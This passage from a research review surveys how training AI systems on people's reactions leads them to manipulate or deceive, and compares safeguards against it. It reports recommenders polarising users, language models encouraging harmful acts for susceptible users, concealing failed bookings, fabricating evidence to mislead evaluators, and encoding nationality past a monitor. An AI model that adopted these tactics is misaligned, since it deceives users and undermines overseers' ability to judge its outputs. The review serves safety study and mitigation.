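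A short calculation shows what the recommender can gain. Showing the left-wing user only left-wing posts earns an average of 12 clicks. If $n$ right-wing posts are enough to bring the user to the limit, polarising them first earns

$$0.1n + 0.75(30-n),$$

which is more than 12 as long as $n$ is at most 16.

The Q-learning algorithm found a policy of this kind. For about the first quarter of the session, it tested a left-wing user's reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, even though the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it showed left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same stages with users it wasn't trained on. It mostly showed centrists what they already liked, since the simulation offered no way to polarise them.

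Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this policy with a simple one that recommends at random for the first ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has done best. The simple policy got a similar number of clicks, which they take as a sign that safer policies could do about as well. But about three of the ten random posts come from the opposing side, so the simple policy also polarises its users somewhat. A better comparison would be a recommender that never shows partisan users opposing posts.

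Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering separates the two policies. A recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. The simple policy doesn't meet this definition because its rule would be the same in that world. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, which also counts the simple policy's accidental effects as influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans also argue that user tampering isn't a form of reward function tampering, because a click always earns the same reward and the recommender changes only how its environment responds. This may explain why Q-learning exploits user tampering, even though it may naturally ignore changes to its own reward function.

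### Language models and simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it towards replies with very good ratings and away from replies with very bad ones. Their algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single conversation, without comparing two replies. Another copy of Llama provided most of the ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini provided the rest.

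There were four settings, with 128,000 different starting points between them. Each conversation lasted one or two turns.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking |
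| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of its replies in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on, even though the algorithm had no special method for exploring new strategies and only reinforced variations that the model happened to produce. The same thing happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

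The model gets good ratings in different ways across the settings. In therapy talk and politics, it tells users what they want to hear. The booking model misleads users about the outcome, much as the agent in the CUDA example hid its failed installation from the log. Only the advice model gets better ratings by changing what the user does later. Williams and colleagues set this up so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, a design they admit is unrealistic.

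Having every user in therapy talk reward bad advice would also be unrealistic, so the experiment used two groups. Susceptible users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Independent users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It still learned to tell the groups apart when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

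A model can gain reward by exploiting susceptible users even if they are a small minority. Suppose an independent user gives 1 point for sound advice and none for encouragement, while a susceptible user does the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, the model averages 0.98 points by advising everyone well, 0.02 by encouraging everyone, and 1 by advising the independent users and encouraging the susceptible ones. Exploiting the susceptible users adds little to the total, but the model loses no points from the other 98% as long as it can distinguish the two groups. This is usually easier with users, who talk about themselves, than with paid evaluators, about whom a model generally has no information.

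The harm was also hard to detect. Trained models often scored about the same as before training on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores did not differ at all, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

### What safety data and judges did

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety data into every round of training. In therapy conversations, this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have thought the remedy had worked.

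The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model trained on them. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, a filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover a missing booking but might never suspect why the model had mentioned the weather. The judge often missed such subtle behaviour in the booking and advice settings. In the therapy talk and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations,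 but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, although its training had never involved written reasoning. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues compare this to motivated reasoning in people. They are cautious about treating these justifications as evidence of intent, because a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its reply.

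Training became unstable when conversations had up to ten turns, and it caused no more harm than training with one or two turns. This provides little evidence about whether influencing the user would increase reward over a longer horizon, because the training method may have been unable to learn such a strategy.

The study's main limitation is that all its users were simulated. The researchers instructed them to reward bad behaviour in certain situations, and the model learned to behave that way. They argue that their results matter if even a small minority of real users would give similar ratings. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't show how many such users there are.

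### Real evaluators and wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with RLHF and then asked human evaluators to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks were paid more for correct judgements. Each comparison covered 250 questions.

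The researchers trained the reading model with two rewards. The general reward came from preferences that users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, had expressed between pairs of replies. The task-specific reward imitated people's judgements of similar arguments about passages. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, without using human ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. It correlated more strongly with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

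| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training, but evaluators became worse at spotting the wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This fits Lang and colleagues' idea of deceptive inflation, except that these evaluators could see the whole answer and mainly lacked the time to check it.

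Wen and colleagues found that between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few careless people don't explain the rise. Reduced effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers used actual correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to lie in the imperfect reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

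The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

This kind of deception is hard to detect. When researchers deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, an earlier method that examines the model's internal activity identified those programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues found that a similar method did little better than guessing on the models they studied.

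The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too much to read properly in three minutes. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each, and the evaluators' verdicts were never used in training. But the two reading rewards did come from human judgements, so in those cases a model optimised for what some people had approved of misled other people.

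### Users' ratings in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into a related problem with a model that was already in wide use. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

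OpenAI attributes the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update in substantial part to users' ratings. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that ChatGPT's training uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a longer account, which OpenAI published shortly afterwards, as saying that the update "introduced an additional reward signal based on user feedback". OpenAI added that its changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

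OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after users reacted well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups. These tests had much the same weakness as the ratings, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to prefer a flattering model in both.

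OpenAI's account is good evidence that optimising for real users' reactions can produce output that pleases them in unwanted ways. It is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed to the problem, because OpenAI made other changes in the same update. The account describes how the model behaved but doesn't measure how its users changed.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may also be very satisfied with it long term.

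### Looking for changes in real users

Language models can change people's beliefs. Costello and colleagues showed this for conspiracy theories. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) cites several other studies in which models changed people's beliefs more effectively than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. But these studies don't show that training a system on users' reactions leads it to change users' beliefs.

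In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai. This is the consumer chatbot of Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. To protect users' privacy, they had a language model classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They asked whether a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, adopt value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

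A severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. In 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Some of these users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people took actions that didn't fit their values, typically sending messages that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no clear case of someone adopting values that weren't their own, but such a change would be hard to recognise within a single conversation.

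The false beliefs mostly developed when Claude confirmed what users already suspected and they built on its answers. Claude seldom invented facts. Flattery can therefore be the first step towards changing someone's beliefs. Most of the people who adopted false beliefs showed no regret, so an objective that relied on their later approval, such as final reward, would probably have counted these conversations as successes.

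Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as we would expect if users' ratings encouraged risky replies. But people who ask for emotional support may rate conversations differently from people who want help with code, so the harmful content may not explain the higher ratings. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes scored a riskier reply above a safer one, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't reliably discourage risky replies.

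The share of risky conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why. Newer models may have behaved differently, users may have come to trust them more, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show what these users would have believed without Claude. Someone who is already convinced that their neighbours are spying on them may look for confirmation wherever they can get it. The study also covers only single conversations, so it can't show whether a belief lasted. But it would miss anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude, so the true number of harmful cases may be higher.

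The table sorts the findings by effect and by whether the people were real.

| Effect | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Output that pleases | Williams and colleagues, therapy talk and politics | The GPT-4o update |
| People misled about the outcome | Williams and colleagues, booking | Wen and colleagues |
| Lasting change in the person | Krueger and colleagues; Kasirzadeh and Evans | Possible cases in Sharma and colleagues, but no evidence that optimisation caused them |

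Optimising for real people's reactions has produced both unwanted flattery and answers that mislead evaluators. The evidence for misleading answers is more rigorous, because Wen and colleagues compared models before and after training and knew which answers were right. None of these studies shows that training on people's reactions has caused a lasting change in real people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained on user ratings, and measuring the volunteers' beliefs and habits at the start and again months later.

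## Objectives and constraints that limit influence on the person

Designers don't have to wait for proof that deployed systems change people before they remove an agent's reasons for doing so. The simplest way is to charge for it. In the earlier recommender example, a person whose tastes have changed gives each provocative item 2 points, while the original person gave each ordinary item 1. Suppose the recommender loses $c$ points for every step on which the person remains changed. The change takes effect from the second step, so over $H$ steps provocative items earn

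$$2H-5-c(H-1),$$

while ordinary items still earn $H$. A charge of 1 lowers the first total to $H-4$, so changing the person never pays, however long the run. Unlike a one-time penalty, this charge grows with the run. A smaller charge isn't enough. At 0.5 per step, influence still pays at horizons of 10 steps or more.

The same penalty would stop the violin tutor, because the pupil's scores are identical. To apply it, the designer also has to know how a person's preferences are changing and which changes to penalize.

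### Penalising departures from a baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) addresses both problems. In its model, a recommender shows a list of items and the user picks one. A vector $u_t$ represents the user's preferences, and picking item $x_t$ is worth $x_t^\top u_t$ to the user. The platform observes the lists and choices but not the preferences.

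To estimate users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on past lists and choices. Given a user's history, the network produces a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The designer supplies a formula, the choice model, that turns this distribution into predicted choices from the next list, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual choices. To forecast the effects of an untried recommender without exposing real users to it, the program takes a list from the recommender, samples a choice from the network, adds both to the history and repeats. But the network may have to extrapolate to lists absent from its training data, so that data should come from many different recommenders.

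The researchers don't try to define bad changes. They pick two courses of preferences that they consider fairly safe and penalise departures from them. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, $u_0$. In the other, $u_t^{rnd}$, preferences develop as they would if the recommender chose its lists at random, which stands in for having no recommender. The departure from a safe course is the gap between two scores for the items the user picks:

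$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{safe}\big].$$

Subtracting a share of each gap from the reward leaves a weighted sum of three scores. With equal weights, the recommender maximises the total of

$$x_t^\top u_t + x_t^\top u_0 + x_t^\top u_t^{rnd}.$$

An item scores well if the user likes it now, would have liked it at the start, and would like it after a period of random recommendations. The measure misses changes that don't affect the scores of the chosen items. If a recommender made a user lose interest in science and then stopped recommending it, $D$ could be zero.

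The test used simulated users whose preferences drift towards those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users towards those preferences.

| Cumulative score of the chosen items | Short-sighted recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By actual preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
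| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty lowered engagement by 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level. The penalised recommender achieved a higher sum partly because it was trained on that sum, but users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to the two safe courses.

These figures come from training on the simulated users. When the recommender trained on the learned model instead, the penalty still raised the sum, from 3.36 to 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice its true score. A platform would use such estimates to decide whether a recommender is safe to release, so an overestimate could lead it to release a harmful one. The predictions stayed fairly accurate when the researchers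 supplied a somewhat wrong choice model. However, the study included no real users, and the researchers had designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate the simulated users.

The random baseline can also favour changing the person. In the constructed recommender example, random choices soon change the person, so the random baseline would give provocative items 2 points and ordinary items 0. Adding only this baseline to the actual preferences gives provocative items 4 points per step and ordinary items 1, so the recommender would change the person despite the penalty. Including the initial preferences as well reverses the result, giving provocative items 1 point and ordinary items 2. But the initial preferences would also keep the violin pupil playing video games. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe courses is incomplete and will penalise some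 harmless changes.

### Ignoring reward that comes through the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the agent's reason to change people instead of penalizing it for changing them. They call part of the state delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent gets no credit for reward that it obtains through its effect on the delicate part.

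For a robot and its user, the calculation starts with how the user's mental state would develop if the robot took a default action $a_0$, such as waiting. It then works out how the task would develop after the action $a$ that the robot is considering, with the user's mental state still following the default course. The robot scores the action by this mixture of two histories:

$$U(a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\big(e_t(a),\,p_t(a_0),\,a_t\big)\Big].$$

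Here $e_t(a)$ is the task state after the robot takes action $a$, and $p_t(a_0)$ is the user's mental state if the robot waits. The robot can't raise its score by changing the user's mental state, because $p_t(a_0)$ doesn't depend on which action it takes.

In the recommender example, with ordinary items as the default, the imagined person keeps their original tastes and gives every provocative item −3, so the recommender has no reason to show one. But with the same approach, the robot that could explain, rush or wait is no longer penalized for losing trust.

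| Value compared with waiting | Ordinary objective | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | 0.971 | 0.800 |
| Rush | 0.810 | 0.905 |

The ordinary objective favours explaining over rushing by 0.161. When the objective leaves out the value that comes through the person, the robot rushes. This objective removes an agent's reason to deceive, but also its reason to repair trust, which a designer may want. It also suits RLHF poorly when the evaluator's whole judgement counts as delicate, because all the reward then comes through the evaluator and the agent is left with nothing to learn from.

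No experiment can directly measure $U(a)$ for effects that take more than one step. After the first step, the task state affects both the rest of the task and the person's reaction. The calculation uses the task state after rushing for one of these effects and the task state after waiting for the other, and a real person can't live through both. A simulator can run both histories with the same random events. Without one, the designer needs further assumptions or an approximation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how the delicate state usually evolves, or holding that state fixed. The last option resembles current-reward-function optimisation, which scores future plans with the present reward function.

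The first test of the idea used a small simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10 points, while a path-specific agent takes the long route for 1 point. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route. It has no incentive to push the person in or to help them out.

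The second test used the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. It treated readers' interests as the delicate state but allowed the recommender to influence their loyalty to the site. All three approximations slowed the drift in readers' interests without meaningfully lowering the recommender's accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. The interests still drifted because these simulated readers become more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing the same topics more often.

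Ignoring a path therefore doesn't keep the person unchanged. The approach is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and Farquhar and colleagues say this seems hard to prove. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. But if the articles that most interest someone also radicalise them, a path-specific recommender would still show those articles, only because they are interesting, and the person would end up just as radical. Natural-shifts reward turned Derek into an unhappy poet in much the same way.

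### Judging after the consequences are known

People can also judge an agent badly because they don't yet know how its advice will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators the consequences before asking for a rating. They compare two ways to value an interaction that leaves the user in mental state $z$:

$$V_{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big],\qquad V_{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}\big[U(s,z;\theta)\big].$$

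$U$ is the total reward the user can expect from state $s$ onwards, given their preferences $\theta$. The foresight value averages $U$ over the user's belief $b$ about the state of the world, and a misleading assistant can change that belief. The hindsight value instead takes the state from a separate world model $P^W$, whose input does not include what the assistant told the user.

In their main experiment, a shop's chatbot advises a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. Buying nothing is worth 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. The chatbot was Llama-2-7B, and a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the chatbot.

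In the main experiment, the chatbot's average rating after training on immediate feedback was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training on hindsight feedback raised the average utility to 0.18 and lowered the rating to 0.41. When the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, the utility was still 0.12. In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. A version similarly trained on immediate feedback recommended one for $1,010 and claimed it had 8K, though the chatbot's information didn't specify the resolution. A version trained on hindsight feedback recommended a suitable television for $1,438.

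The researchers then tested two versions of another model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Regret meant choosing to return the product. People initially rated the two chatbots almost equally, even though one served them much better. This is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings for such tasks, although simulated customers had provided all the training feedback. As a check, Liang and colleagues compared the simulated customer's preference with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and the two matched every time.

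Ratings given in hindsight help only if the outcome shows the person the mistake. In the study with people, those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings couldn't show whether a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with simulated users, a model learned to discourage trips that its booking tool couldn't book.

The assistant can also exploit errors in the world model. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to alter these errors, because what it tells the user is not an input to the world model. But if the world model wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks down, the assistant gains by steering users to that brand.

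The method protects people least when the assistant has changed what they want. Both formulas use the same fixed $\theta$, but a real judge's preferences may have moved by the time the consequences are known. Hindsight feedback then amounts to final reward, and Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve. Waiting longer can make this worse. The paper's theorem concerns an evaluator who sees $N$ steps of consequences and chooses the better outcome with a probability that grows with its advantage. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the consequences left out can shift the comparison by at most

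$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.95$, this is 6.8 points after 20 steps and 0.11 after 100. A long wait therefore shows the evaluator almost the whole outcome, but it also gives the agent more time to change a real evaluator's preferences. Designers could show simulated outcomes to the person before the agent has influenced them, or to somebody else. This would prevent the agent from influencing the evaluator, but the evaluator's preferences may differ from those of the person who has to live with the result.

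### Approving each step in advance

Hindsight feedback rewards an agent for what its actions lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, see a danger in this, because an agent can use one step to distort the evaluation of a later one. Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, trains the agent to maximise only

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

at each step. The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent gets no credit for later rewards, so any long-term planning that training encourages has to come from the overseer.

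This lets the overseer treat the recommender and the violin tutor differently, even though both score −3 for the first step towards changing the person and 1 for the alternative. The recommender shows ordinary items unless someone adds more than 4 points of approval for a provocative one. The tutor's overseer can add 5 points for the first lesson because they expect the pupil to benefit. This still requires the overseer to decide that violin lessons deserve approval. Approval can also correct the short-sightedness that leads to clickbait. In the earlier example, deducting more than 1 point for the foreseeable loss of trust is enough.

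Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same rewards. In one test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct but not for being thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but wrote better programs.

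Such cooperation between steps can be subtle. In another test, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. The data was constructed so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's finances with suspicion. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not change the decisions.

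In a simple grid, an agent had to push one block into a hole. It could earn a second reward by first blocking the camera that ended the task. A fully short-sighted agent with good approval pushed in one block, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

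None of these tests involved a person whose beliefs or preferences could change. They support the claim that MONA prevents strategies in which one step sets up the reward for another. MONA does not stop an agent from flattering or misleading the overseer within a single step, so the robot that placed its gripper in front of the camera could still win approval. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that MONA cannot solve sycophancy.

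The approval also must not depend on what happens afterwards. When the researchers calculated it by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task, the trained model again learned to hint at nationality. They take this as a warning about hindsight feedback and would rather combine approval given in advance with other ways of catching single-step deception.

The overseer of a shopping chatbot may not know the products well enough to judge each answer in advance, so evaluating answers in hindsight works better there. Approval in advance is better suited to long tasks in which early steps can shape later evaluations.

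Experiments by Krueger and colleagues showed that a discount factor of 0 may not be enough to make training short-sighted, either. An overseer who keeps revising the approval based on results could also make training far-sighted again.

An agent trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An agent would be unlikely to learn such a move if it needed a person's approval first. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

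### Limiting changes in trust and protecting autonomy

Tsoi and colleagues name two further safeguards for agents that model a person's mental state: limits on how fast an agent may change the person's trust, and terms in the objective that preserve the person's autonomy. They leave both for future work and give no formula or test for either.

A simple limit would forbid any action that moves trust too far from where waiting would leave it. In the robot example, a limit of 0.15 in either direction would forbid explaining, which raises the probability of high trust by 0.18 relative to waiting, but allow rushing, which lowers it by 0.10. A limit of, say, 0.05 on decreases alone would allow explaining and forbid rushing. But like the earlier rule against low trust, it would still let the robot rush while concealing its near-collisions.

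A limit on each step also allows slow manipulation. If the comparison with waiting restarts at every step, each small change becomes part of the next baseline, and ten changes of 0.05 can add up to 0.5. Kanwal and Tran's constraint on bounded influence addresses this by also limiting the total change.

A working version would have to measure trust often, without relying on cues that the robot can fake, such as nods at a chime. Tsoi and colleagues note that questionnaires interrupt the interaction, so researchers mostly use them afterwards to check other measures. They suggest estimating mental states from gaze, posture and distance, or from physiological signals such as brain activity. Even perfect measurements of trust would not be enough to tell how much of a change the robot caused. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare people who met the robot with similar people for whom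 it only waited. If 56% of one group and 74% of the other had high trust, a standard test at the 5% significance level would need about 106 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of 2 percentage points would take about 9,600 in each group. A robot working with one person therefore has to rely on a model to estimate the small changes that slow manipulation would use.

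Autonomy is harder to measure because people disagree about what it is. A designer might check whether users still reject bad advice, can do the task without the agent, or approve of its influence once they know how it works. Each measure would penalise some useful help. A person who hands over a tedious job, for example, usually gets worse at doing it. An agent could also game some of these measures. If the objective rewarded user overrides, the agent could make small, obvious mistakes for the user to correct.

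### Assumptions, protection and costs

| Proposal | What it assumes | Influence it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for departing from a baseline | An accurate model of preferences and choices, and an acceptable baseline | Changes that lead to choices the baseline preferences would score badly | Welcome changes such as learning the violin, and 30% of engagement in simulation |
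| Path-specific objective | A known and stable delicate state, and a way to simulate its default course | Changing the person as a means to more reward | The incentive to repair trust or to teach, while side effects remain |
| Hindsight feedback | Outcomes that expose mistakes, a sound world model and a judge with unchanged preferences | False promises about what will happen | Simulated or delayed outcomes, and possible approval from people the agent has won over |
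| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step without seeing its results | Influence that pays only through later steps | Good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise, while single-step flattery remains |
| Limit on changes in trust | Reliable estimates of trust with and without the agent's action | Sudden changes, and slow ones if there is also a total limit | Quick repair of trust after a mistake |
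| Autonomy term | A measure of autonomy that the agent can't game | Dependence or loss of choice, as the designer defines them | Some useful delegation |
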